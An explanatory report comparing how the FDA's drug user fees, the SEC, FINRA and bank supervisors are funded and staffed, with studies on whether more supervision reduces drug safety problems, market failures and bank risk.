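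The main direct charge in the FAA's budget is for aircraft that cross American-controlled airspace without landing in the country. These overflight fees were expected to raise $167 million in 2026, but the money goes to a program that subsidises flights to small communities, not to safety inspections.

The NRC charges companies by the hour to review a reactor design, but the FAA generally doesn't bill manufacturers for the thousands of hours it spends on a new airliner. Passengers pay most of that cost, including those who will never fly on the plane. The trust fund's income rises with air travel, but Congress decides how much the FAA can spend, so the agency can't automatically hire more inspectors when more people fly.

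The FAA could not easily charge every aircraft the same annual fee, as the NRC does with reactors. Splitting the FAA's safety budget equally among all registered aircraft would cost about $5,800 per aircraft a year, which would be trivial for an airliner but a serious expense for the owner of a small private plane.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority gets most of its income from charges on the companies and people it regulates, including airlines, airports, manufacturers and pilots. Charges vary by type of licence and approval, so a large airline pays far more than a private pilot. Because a separate company, NATS, runs air traffic control for aircraft flying over the country, the authority's total budget is a better starting point for an oversight ratio than the FAA's, although it also covers work such as protecting customers when travel companies fail.

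## How do drug companies' fees pay for drug review, and what have the fees changed?

Drug companies pay about three-quarters of what the FDA spends on reviewing prescription drugs. The arrangement began with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), which Congress passed because reviews were slow. At the time, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70% of new medicines won approval in another country first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026).

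The FDA had a backlog of overdue applications and too few reviewers to clear it. Companies were losing sales while their patents ran down, and patients, most visibly AIDS activists, were demanding faster access to new drugs.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that wants the fees renewed, says the median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones, which are for drugs that could greatly improve treatment of a serious condition. It credits the Act with the whole improvement, but it compares an average for 1992 with medians for today. A few very long reviews raise an average much more than a median, so part of the drop may come from the change of measure.

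### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Under the Act, companies pay fees, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and commits to deadlines. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. These periods begin after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the targets are 12 and 8 months from submission.

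The FDA promises to decide on a drug by a deadline, so turning it down on time also meets the goal. The agency met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. It met only 25 of 32 goals for procedural matters, such as scheduling meetings with companies.

Companies have a strong reason to accept the bargain. A drug that sells $1 billion a year brings in about $83 million a month. The fee for a full application is now $4.6 million, which is less than two days of those sales.

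The Act expires every five years, so the FDA and the industry renegotiate its terms and Congress has to renew it. The 1997 renewal shortened the deadlines. The 2002 renewal let the FDA spend a limited amount of fee money on monitoring drugs after approval. The current version has more than 250 commitments on top of the review goals, including pilot programs, public meetings and new guidance for companies, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025).

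### The next renewal

The current terms run out on 30 September 2027. The FDA (2026) confirmed in May that its negotiations with industry had ended, and it published the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 in August. The public comment period closed in October. The FDA must send a final package to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to the law firm Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

Most of the proposal continues existing programs, but some fees would change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a 50% discount on the application fee for companies that include data from an early-stage trial in the United States. Only American companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. The FDA could also extend a review deadline once, by three months, to resolve problems that its inspectors find at a factory.

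The FDA could offer the discount without losing income, because under the current formula it sets fees to reach a fixed total. Other applicants would pay more to make up the difference. Companies paid the equivalent of 68 full application fees in fiscal 2025. If half of those had been at half price, the FDA would have needed to raise the full fee by a third to collect the same amount.

Congress still has to pass the new terms. In November, a senior FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

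### The accounts for fiscal 2025

The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* covers the whole drug review program, including what taxpayers contribute.

| Fiscal 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees collected, after refunds | $1,457.9 million |
| Fees spent | $1,359.7 million |
| Appropriations spent | $399.0 million |
| Total spent | $1,758.6 million |
| Staff | 5,153 FTE |

The ratios below use these figures, with American spending on medicines in 2024 as the measure of industry size. *Understanding the Use of Medicines in the U.S. 2025*, by the health data company IQVIA, puts that spending at $487 billion after discounts and rebates.

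| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending paid by fees | $1,359.7 million ÷ $1,758.6 million | 77% |
| Cost per FTE | $1,758.6 million ÷ 5,153 | $341,000 |
| Cost per new application | $1,758.6 million ÷ 157 | $11.2 million |
| Staff per new application | 5,153 ÷ 157 | 33 |
| Cost as a share of medicine spending | $1.759 billion ÷ $487 billion | 0.36% |
| Staff per billion dollars of medicine spending | 5,153 ÷ 487 | 10.6 |

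Drug review's cost per FTE is close to the NRC's, which was about $347,000 in fiscal 2026. But relative to industry revenue, drug review is much cheaper than nuclear oversight, which costs about 3.1% of the value of the electricity nuclear plants produce.

The revenue ratios would be lower if sales were measured without subtracting manufacturers' rebates. *National Trends in Prescription Drug Expenditures and Projections for 2025* (Tichy et al., 2025) estimates 2024 spending on that basis at $806 billion. With that figure, drug review costs 0.22% of sales and employs 6.4 people per billion dollars. Both sales estimates also include generic drugs, whose makers pay for their own reviews through a separate program, so excluding generics would raise the ratios.

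Reviewing one more application would cost much less than the average cost of $11.2 million per application, because the 157 new applications are only part of the FDA's work. In the same year the agency also received 280 requests to approve new uses or make similar changes to existing drugs, and 3,454 requests to change how a drug is made. In fiscal 2023 and 2024 it oversaw an average of nearly 12,000 active commercial programs testing experimental drugs, and received more than 4,500 meeting requests a year.

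### How the FDA sets the fees

The NRC bills companies by the hour for reviews, but the FDA pools its drug fees and spends them across the whole review program. A formula in the Act sets the FDA's target for how much to raise each year. It starts with the previous year's target, leaves out certain temporary items, and adds several adjustments.

| Step, fiscal 2025 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
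| Base revenue | 1,358.8 |
| Inflation | +55.9 |
| Hiring and keeping specialist staff | +4.0 |
| Workload | +1.5 |
| New posts agreed in the 2022 renewal | +14.2 |
| Operating reserve | +5.0 |
| Other costs agreed in the 2022 renewal | +39.4 |
| Target revenue | 1,478.7 |

The inflation adjustment, 4.1% in 2025, follows consumer prices and the FDA's own payroll costs. The workload adjustment is meant to pay for more reviewers if applications and other submissions rise for a sustained period. The FDA forecasts its workload with statistical models, and managers then decide how many extra people the agency needs.

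The operating reserve protects the program if fee income falls or Congress is late with the budget. The FDA has to keep at least 10 weeks' worth of operating money. It raises fees if it expects to have less than that and lowers them if it expects to have more than 14 weeks' worth. At the end of fiscal 2025 it had about 11.5 weeks' worth, or $335 million.

Once the FDA has a revenue target, it raises 80% of the money from annual fees on approved products and 20% from application fees. For fiscal 2025 it needed $1,183 million from product fees and expected to collect 2,929 of them, so it set each at $403,889. It needed the other $295.7 million from an expected 69 or so full applications, so it set that fee at $4,310,002. The fee is half that for an application that doesn't need clinical data on safety or effectiveness.

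The annual fees make the FDA's income much steadier. In fiscal 2024, application fees brought in 25% less than expected because companies submitted fewer applications that required a fee. Annual product fees came in 6% above the estimate, so the total was only 0.1% short. If the FDA had relied on application fees alone, a single year with fewer applications might have forced it to cut staff.

For fiscal 2027, a full application costs $4,600,753 and the annual fee is $416,857 per product, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Both are lower than in 2026, when they were $4,682,003 and $442,213. A company pays the annual fee on at most five products for each approved application. It doesn't pay the application fee again if it resubmits a drug that the FDA turned down.

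Many applicants pay nothing. Drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt, and a small business can get a waiver for its first application. Applicants paid no fee on 43% of applications in fiscal 2025, counting each half-fee application as half an application. Other companies' fees help fund these reviews, which would be harder to arrange if each company paid only for its own review.

### The floors under public funding

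Congress could have used the fees as an excuse to stop funding drug review. To prevent that, the Act lets the FDA collect and spend fees only if three conditions are met.

The first covers the whole agency. Its appropriation for salaries and expenses, excluding fees and certain rent, must be at least its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. In fiscal 2025 the minimum was $1.59 billion and the actual amount was $3.52 billion.

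Second, Congress must specify the amount of fees in its annual spending laws, so companies can't increase the FDA's budget without Congress's consent.

The third condition is that the FDA must spend at least as much of its appropriations on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. It spent $148 million in 1997, which made the minimum for 2025 $287.6 million. The FDA spent $399.0 million that year, about $111 million more than the minimum.

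These floors preserve the value of taxpayers' 1997 contribution, but not their share of the program's cost. Fees covered 7% of that cost in 1993 and 78% in 2024, because industry paid for almost all of the program's growth. If the FDA had spent only the legal minimum from appropriations in 2025 and fees had made up the difference, the industry's share would have been about 84%.

If appropriations fell even slightly below a required minimum, the FDA would lose the right to more than a billion dollars in fees. Congress therefore has a strong reason to keep funding the agency, but a modest budget cut could stop most drug reviews. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* list of meetings for the latest negotiations includes talks on making these funding conditions more resilient.

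### Money without staff

The FDA has struggled to fill posts even when it has the money. The workload adjustment funded four new reviewer posts in its main drug centre in fiscal 2025, but the centre had hired only one reviewer for them by the end of the year.

The 2022 renewal also funded 352 new posts over five years. By September 2025, three years into the agreement, the FDA had filled 275 of them (78%). Hiring had slowed, however, and the FDA had filled only 17 of the 44 posts it allocated to its drug and biologics centres for fiscal 2025.

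In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers or inspectors, but reviewers depend on staff who organise meetings, manage documents and run computer systems.

The drug review program nevertheless grew from 5,001 to 5,153 FTE in fiscal 2025. Headquarters gained 123 FTE and the biologics centre gained 96, while the main drug centre lost 41 and the inspections office 30. Someone who left halfway through the year still counts as half an FTE, so the full effect of the departures may not appear until the 2026 figures.

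The program's unspent fees rose by $117 million to $414 million. Unfilled posts probably weren't the main cause, because payroll spending from fees went up by 6%. The FDA attributes the drop in its overall spending to a one-off reduction in operating costs.

In April 2026, patient groups and other stakeholders asked whether the FDA could hire and keep enough people under the next agreement. Higher fees won't speed up reviews if experienced staff leave faster than the agency can replace them.

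### Did the fees make reviews faster?

Reviews became much faster after 1992, but the fees arrived together with more staff and new deadlines. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) tried to separate the effects of staffing and funding. Their paper, *Approval Times for New Drugs*, compares the time the FDA took to approve new drugs with the size of its review staff and the source of their funding. Approvals were faster when the FDA had more review staff, while the source of the funding made little difference.

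If that is right, Congress could have got much of the same speed by hiring the same number of reviewers with tax money. But fees and staff numbers rose together in the 1990s, so their effects are hard to separate. It is also unclear whether Congress would have paid for the extra reviewers without the fees, and it hadn't done so before 1992.

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market because of the Act, and valued the extra sales and the benefit to patients at $18 billion to $31 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, that is equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years.

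To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under the first two versions of the Act and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed, as an extreme case, that the Act caused all the harm these drugs did, which came to 56,000 life-years lost. Their lowest estimate of the benefit is more than three times that.

Two limitations weaken the comparison. The life-years gained were converted from an amount of money rather than counted from patients who lived longer. The estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on the market but turned out to be more dangerous than the FDA had realised.

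### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

A deadline may lead reviewers to approve a drug before they have resolved their doubts. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines, and compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

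| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued a version of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs had these problems, so the true effect on withdrawals could be small or very large. In letters to the journal, FDA researchers also disputed the data.

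Another difficulty is that drugs with ambiguous evidence take longer to review, so they could end up close to the deadline and have more safety problems later even if the deadline itself did no harm. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees of outside experts suggested that deadlines might cut short the last stage of discussion.

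Studies have reached conflicting results on whether faster reviews in general are linked to more side effects. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) found more reports of serious side effects for drugs that had faster reviews. *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no significant link. Both used reports of side effects, and the number of reports depends on how many people take a drug and how often doctors report problems.

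Simply comparing drugs approved before and after 1992 doesn't settle the matter either. In 2002, GAO found that companies had withdrawn 3.1% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 for safety reasons, and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank and colleagues, 2014), which followed drugs for longer, estimated that 27% of drugs approved after the Act received a new black-box warning or left the market within 16 years, compared with 21% of those approved before it. Drugs may have become riskier, but the FDA may also have become better at finding problems or readier to issue warnings.

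The evidence against deadlines is therefore stronger than the evidence against fast review. A regulator could reduce deadline pressure by allowing more time for difficult cases, as the proposed three-month extension would do for factory problems. It could also hire enough people to finish most reviews well before the deadline.

### Do the fees capture the regulator?

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Critics of the fees argue that the FDA can't be fully independent of companies that pay for most of its drug reviews. If the Act lapsed, the agency would lose about three-quarters of the program's funding, so every five years it needs terms that the industry will support.

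The industry also has far more access to the negotiations than patients do. The FDA lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups and other stakeholders. The 57 include meetings of specialist subgroups, and several often took place on the same day, but the gap is still large. The agenda for the September public meeting on the proposal listed industry negotiators presenting parts of the proposal alongside FDA officials, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2026).

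Critics also point to the FDA's 2021 approval of Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. In 2020, none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the company's main trial was good evidence that the drug worked. A congressional investigation later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had not properly documented some of their contacts. The case shows that the agency can get too close to a company, but not that the fees were the reason, since patient groups had also pressed hard for approval.

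Defenders of the fees reply that the FDA makes no money by approving a drug. The company pays when it applies, whatever the decision. Companies pay annual fees only on approved products, but more approvals don't increase the FDA's total income. The formula sets a revenue target first and then divides it among the products, so an extra approved drug slightly lowers the fee for the others.

The FDA also says that its fee negotiations cover the review process, such as deadlines, meetings and staff, but not policy. The distinction is not always clear. The latest talks covered how the agency should use evidence from patients' ordinary medical care and work with companies developing drugs for rare diseases. Decisions about process can affect how much evidence a company needs and how hard reviewers press for more.

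The FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications from fiscal 2024 in the first round of review, according to its preliminary data. This is somewhat reassuring, because an agency that approved whatever its funders submitted would have higher rates. But companies usually consult the FDA before they apply and may drop weak drugs early, so the rates aren't enough to judge whether its standards are high enough.

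The stronger version of the capture argument is therefore that fees skew the FDA's priorities, not that they act as bribes. Companies negotiate mainly over the speed and predictability of reviews, and the FDA has to report every year on how well it met those goals. Late decisions are easier to count than harm that a more careful review would have prevented. Fees originally couldn't pay for monitoring drugs after approval, which fits this concern, although later renewals have put much more money into safety.

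Congress could end the program's dependence on fees by paying for all of it. Replacing the fees spent in 2025 would have cost taxpayers $1.36 billion, or about $4 per American. This would remove the industry's financial leverage, but reviewers would depend on Congress for continued funding and would still face pressure from patients and companies to work faster.

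## What do financial regulators' resources show about whether more supervision helps?

In April 2026 the SEC asked Congress for $1.908 billion and 4,177 full-time-equivalent staff for fiscal 2027 (CIO, *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC*). Atkins (2025), the SEC's chairman, told Congress that the agency had $2.149 billion in both 2024 and 2025, so the new request is 11% lower. The SEC's budget requests had risen for seven years before falling in each of the last two, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026).

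Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) gives a higher 2027 total of $2.08 billion. It compares this with actual spending of $2.2 billion in 2025, so the total probably includes everything the SEC expects to spend, including money left over from earlier years.

The SEC's workforce has shrunk faster than its budget. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) found that 871 people, about 18% of the staff, left in fiscal 2025. The SEC had 4,907 employees in October 2024 and about 4,000 in January 2026, fewer than its average for any year since 2014. The 2027 request would increase staff by 3.8% from 2026 but leave the agency about 15% smaller than in October 2024.

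| | Staff, October 2024 | Left in fiscal 2025 | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 1,305 | 235 | 18% |
| Examinations | 1,079 | 150 | 14% |
| Corporation Finance | 429 | 58 | 14% |
| Trading and Markets | 276 | 60 | 22% |
| Investment Management | 219 | 53 | 24% |
| Whole agency | 4,907 | 871 | 18% |

The SEC didn't dismiss anyone in response to the administration's orders to shrink the workforce. Of the 871 people who left, 599 took early retirement, a buyout or deferred resignation, and people with at least 20 years' service were especially likely to leave. The Investment Management division told the agency's human resources staff that it had lost expertise in writing rules and in the main law on investment funds. A ratio of staff to industry size can't show this loss of expertise, because it counts a new recruit and a 20-year veteran equally.

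GAO also interviewed 61 SEC employees, and 48 of them described problems caused by the departures. One supervisor's team had its target for reviewing company disclosures cut by 20%. The 61 were not a representative sample, and GAO spoke to them in May and June 2025, soon after most of the departures.

### Advisers and examiners

The SEC registers about 16,000 investment advisers, which are firms that manage people's money or advise them on investments. Its Examinations division visits them to check their records and how they treat clients. In the early 2020s it examined roughly 15% of them a year, or one examination every six or seven years for the average adviser. The SEC chooses advisers partly by risk, so some wait much longer.

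The table takes the SEC's total staff and budget from the 2027 request. Its examiner count is the 1,079 employed in October 2024 minus the 150 who left. The last two rows assume that the SEC oversees capital markets worth $110 trillion, an estimate from House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025), who were asking for more money for the agency.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
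| Budget per FTE | $1.908 billion ÷ 4,177 | $457,000 |
| Staff per registered adviser | 4,177 ÷ 16,000 | 0.26 |
| Advisers per member of the Examinations division | 16,000 ÷ 929 | 17 |
| Staff per trillion dollars of capital markets | 4,177 ÷ 110 | 38 |
| Budget per trillion dollars of capital markets | $1.908 billion ÷ 110 | $17.3 million |

The SEC has one employee for every four advisers, but most of those employees never examine an adviser. They investigate fraud, read company filings, write rules or run computer systems. Even the figure of 17 advisers per examiner overstates how many staff are available to examine advisers, because the same division also examines brokers, investment funds, stock exchanges and clearing agencies.

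If examinations fell by the same proportion as the division's staff, the share of advisers examined each year would drop from 15% to about 13%, or about one examination per adviser every eight years. Jessica Magee, a lawyer at Holland & Knight who defends clients in SEC enforcement cases, expects that newly registered advisers could wait longer for a review. The SEC could limit the damage by shortening examinations or choosing targets better, but a higher examination rate could then hide a drop in quality.

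The last two rows of the table can't be compared with the revenue ratios for nuclear power, aviation or drugs. The $110 trillion is the value of the markets, not what the financial industry earns from them. Dividing by such a large number makes almost any regulator look small.

### Fees that don't follow the workload

Congress sets the SEC's budget each year, and a small fee on sales of shares and some other securities covers it. Stock exchanges pay the fee to the agency and pass the cost on to brokers, who usually charge it to investors.

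The SEC adjusts the rate so that the fees bring in roughly the amount Congress has approved. If that amount were $2 billion and investors sold $100 trillion of securities in a year, the SEC would charge $20 per million dollars of sales. If sales doubled, it would halve the rate to $10 and still collect $2 billion, so it couldn't hire more staff to oversee the extra trading.

The FDA's drug fees can rise with its workload, and the NRC bills companies for the hours it spends on their applications. But an investment adviser pays the SEC nothing for an examination, however long it takes. Most of the SEC's funding comes from people who trade shares, who may have no connection with that adviser.

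A regulator's workload can grow much faster than its budget. Gensler (2024), then the SEC's chairman, told Congress that the number of share transactions had doubled in five years and that tips, complaints and referrals had risen from about 16,700 in 2019 to more than 40,000 in 2023. He asked for $2.594 billion for fiscal 2025, but Congress kept the budget at $2.149 billion. Gensler had a strong reason to stress the workload because he was asking for money, and the rise in tips may partly reflect greater willingness to report wrongdoing. But even if the extra work was real, nothing in the fee system would have made the budget grow.

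Political attention seems to affect a financial regulator's funding more than the size of the market does. Jackson and Roe point out that Congress cut the SEC's funding during the stock market boom of the 1990s, then increased it after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. An agency funded this way can be short of staff during a boom, when fraud is easiest to hide.

### Overseers outside the SEC

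The SEC supervises two private bodies that do much of the routine checking in American securities markets. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. It examines more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which fund it mainly through fees. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms and gets most of its money from companies listed on the stock market.

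The figures for FINRA and the PCAOB below are rounded, and reflect their size in about 2025.

| | Budget | Staff | Staff per trillion dollars of capital markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, 2027 request | $1.9 billion | 4,177 | 38 |
| FINRA | about $1.5 billion | about 4,000 | 36 |
| PCAOB | about $0.4 billion | about 900 | 8 |
| Total | about $3.8 billion | about 9,100 | 83 |

Including the two bodies roughly doubles both the budget and the staff.

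Jackson and Roe's figures for 2005 show the same effect. They report 23.75 securities regulators per million Americans, or about 7,000 people. That is well above the SEC's workforce in any year, so their count must include other bodies.

FINRA doesn't need Congress to approve its budget, so it can raise fees and hire people when its work grows. But it depends on the firms it oversees for funding, and people from the industry sit on its board. The SEC is supposed to guard against this conflict of interest. Its Trading and Markets division, which oversees FINRA and the stock exchanges, lost 22% of its staff in fiscal 2025.

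Work can also move between the SEC and these bodies. The SEC's budget request for 2026 included about $100 million in case it took over the PCAOB's work. If that had happened, the SEC's budget and staff would have grown relative to the market without any increase in total oversight.

### Supervisors inside the banks

Three federal agencies supervise most American banks, and none of them depends on Congress for its annual budget. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charges the national banks it supervises, with larger and riskier banks paying more. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) gets most of its money from the premiums banks pay to insure their customers' deposits. The Federal Reserve earns most of its income from interest on the securities it holds, and it also charges the largest banks for supervision.

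This independence lets bank supervisors expand without waiting for a vote. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by roughly half after the financial crisis of 2007–09. But many banks can choose between a national and a state charter, so a supervisor that depends on their payments could lose income by being strict.

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) puts costs in 2017 at $1.6 billion for supervision at the Federal Reserve, $1.9 billion for the FDIC and $1.2 billion for the OCC. The total, $4.7 billion, is about $247 million per trillion dollars of assets at the banking groups under the Federal Reserve. That rate is 14 times the SEC's budget per trillion dollars of capital markets, and about seven times the combined figure for the SEC, FINRA and the PCAOB.

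The gap exists partly because the ratios measure different things. The FDIC's costs include winding up failed banks, and a dollar of bank assets is not equivalent to a dollar of shares. But governments also have a reason to watch banks more closely. If a bank fails, the government may have to repay its depositors, whereas investors normally bear their own losses when a share price falls.

The OCC and the Federal Reserve supervise the largest banks continuously. They assign a team of examiners to each bank, and some of the examiners work in the bank's offices all year. Examiners can attend meetings, ask for internal reports and follow up on problems without waiting for the next scheduled examination. This is similar to the NRC's use of resident inspectors, and far more intensive than visiting an investment adviser every six or seven years.

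Even a large resident team can miss a serious problem. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades made in London, although the OCC had dozens of examiners based at the bank. But *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, argues that it's nearly impossible to tell from a single bank failure whether the supervisors made a mistake. A careful bank with competent supervisors can still fail through bad luck. Researchers therefore need to compare many banks or countries to learn whether supervision works in general.

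### Do bigger regulators go with bigger markets?

An influential 2006 study by the economists La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer suggested that public enforcement had little to do with how well a country's securities markets developed. They instead credited rules that help investors sue, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. They measured public enforcement by regulators' formal powers.

Jackson and Roe repeated the analysis with their own figures for regulators' resources. Their main sample had staffing figures for 38 countries and budget figures for 34. They compared these figures with the stock market's total value, the amount of trading, the number of listed companies and the money raised in initial public offerings. They accounted for national income, the quality of the courts and shareholders' legal rights.

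The results reversed the earlier finding. In tests that included both staffing and private enforcement, countries with more regulatory staff had significantly larger markets in 19 of 20 versions of the analysis. Strict disclosure rules were also associated with larger markets, but rules that made it easier to sue generally were not.

An increase of $108,600 in the regulator's budget per billion dollars of GDP was associated with a stock market almost twice the average size. The American budget was about $83,200 per billion dollars of GDP, so an increase that large would more than double it. The estimate is therefore little help in judging whether adding 5% to the SEC's budget would make a difference.

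Unusual countries account for some of the strength of the result. Hong Kong has both a very large market and a very well-staffed regulator. Nigeria's reported regulatory budget was four times America's relative to GDP, and Jackson and Roe suspected a misplaced decimal point. Removing Nigeria alone made the link stronger, but when they used a method that gives less weight to such outliers, staffing was statistically significant in only eight of 20 versions of the analysis and budgets in 11.

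A bigger problem is that good regulators may attract investors, but a country with many shareholders may also demand a bigger regulator. Jackson and Roe think both happen, but their data can't separate the two effects. They also found no consistent link between regulators' resources and how efficient or stable markets were. A large stock market is only a rough sign that investors are well protected.

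### The supervisors who stayed in Little Rock

A better test would take supervisors away from some firms for reasons unrelated to those firms. Something close to this happened in 1983 to American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) used it to measure what supervision achieves in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. The figures below come from a 2018 version of their paper.

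Twelve regional offices supervised these associations. The office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock until September 1983, when it moved to Dallas at short notice, mainly for better transport links. The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they had almost 500 associations between them. A few years later, a supervisor normally handled at most three.

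The office took more than two years to recover. New supervisors needed training, and a government drive to cut staff discouraged recruitment. Examinations per association fell by 28%, and many of those that took place lasted less than a day. In early 1986 the other regions sent 250 people to carry out examinations for six weeks.

Kandrac and Schlusche looked only at federally chartered associations, which followed the same rules everywhere. They compared changes at associations in the affected region after the move with changes at those elsewhere over the same period.

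| Outcome in the affected region | Change relative to other regions |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments as a share of assets, average after the move | up 3.5 to 5 percentage points |
| The same share by the end of 1985 | up about 7 percentage points |
| Total assets | 15% to 21% higher |
| Reported capital as a share of assets | up 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Capital without accounting devices, as a share of assets | down about 1 percentage point |

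Capital absorbs a bank's losses, and at the time it averaged about 3.5% of assets. An association with that much capital would lose all of it if it put an extra 7% of its assets into risky property and lost half of that investment. The danger would not have shown in official reports, because the associations used accounting devices to make their capital look stronger. Supervisors with time to judge the quality of loans and capital had a better chance of noticing it.

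The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the supervisors from other regions arrived. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, didn't increase their risky lending. Both findings make it harder to blame the local economy. Oil prices are also harder to blame. Texas and Louisiana depended on oil, but Arkansas produced little, and associations there still took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisory office.

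Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervisors led to about 24 more failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, or over $10 billion in 2018 dollars. Keeping the 37 people who left would have cost about $22 million over two years, assuming $300,000 a year each in 2018 dollars. The failure estimate is rough because it applies a relationship from other regions to the affected one. Even if the estimate is far too high, the savings from keeping the staff would still exceed their pay.

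This is strong evidence that removing nearly all supervision can be disastrous, but weaker evidence about smaller changes, such as the SEC's loss of 18% of its staff. The associations were also unusually tempted to gamble because Congress had just allowed them to make riskier investments, many had little capital left to lose, and insurance protected their depositors. Firms with more to lose might behave better without supervision.

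### How much more work is a larger bank?

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) studied more ordinary differences in supervision, using records of the hours that Federal Reserve staff spent on about 770 banking groups between 1998 and 2014. The average group received about 1,500 hours a year, less than one full-time person works. The estimates here come from the 2021 version of the paper.

Supervisors spend more time on banks that look likely to fail, so simply comparing banks that get more and fewer hours can make supervision seem useless or even harmful. Eisenbach and colleagues looked instead for differences in hours that didn't depend on a bank's own condition. A bank gets less attention when other banks in its Federal Reserve district need a lot of it. A bank that is among the largest in its district gets more attention than a bank of the same size that is not among the largest in its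 own. Small, healthy banks also get fewer hours in the year after an examination, because the Fed only has to examine them every two years.

With this method, doubling the hours reduced a bank's chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. Severe stress means failure or one of the two worst supervisory ratings. Without the correction, the effect was close to zero. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) also found that the largest banks in each district, which receive extra attention, had less risky loans and less volatile results, without lower growth or profits.

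The estimate for outright failure needs more caution. Doubling the hours appears to reduce the chance of failure by about 1 percentage point, but the average chance was only 0.5%. The chance can't fall below zero, so this estimate makes sense only for small changes in hours.

The meaning of any ratio of staff to industry size depends on whether larger banks need proportionally more supervision. The New York Fed's 2016 post reported that a bank twice as large received only 62% more hours of supervision. The later work revised that account by separating the hours supervisors actually spend from the hours they would need to keep a larger bank equally safe.

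| What the estimate measures | Extra hours for a bank twice as large |
|---|---|
| Hours spent, 2016 estimate | 62% |
| Hours spent, 2021 estimate | almost 100% |
| Hours spent, 2021 estimate, with separate adjustments for banks above $10 billion | about 74% |
| Hours needed for the same level of safety | about 52% |

Splitting a large bank into two equal halves would therefore increase the hours needed to supervise it by about a third. Supervisors use most of the hours they save on large banks to make those banks safer, because the failure of a large bank can do much more damage to the economy.

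A fixed ratio of staff to assets or revenue doesn't account for these economies of scale. If supervisors based the ratio on an industry of small firms and applied it to one with a few very large firms, they would get more staff than they needed for the same level of safety. They might still want the extra staff if a very large firm's failure would be especially harmful. The size of these economies is also uncertain. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that a bank twice as large needs 43% to 69% more supervisory hours, depending on how they measured trouble.

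Risk affects hours even more than size does. A bank rated 3, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), received about 3.7 times as many hours as a bank of the same size rated 1.

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve shifted supervisors' hours towards large banks. Hours at banks with less than $10 billion in assets fell by more than 20%, after allowing for size and risk, even though total staff grew. Large banks became safer, but risk rose more at small banks than it fell at large ones, so the average bank became riskier. Eisenbach and colleagues also estimate that bank distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and its aftermath if the Fed had had its 2014 staffing in 2007.

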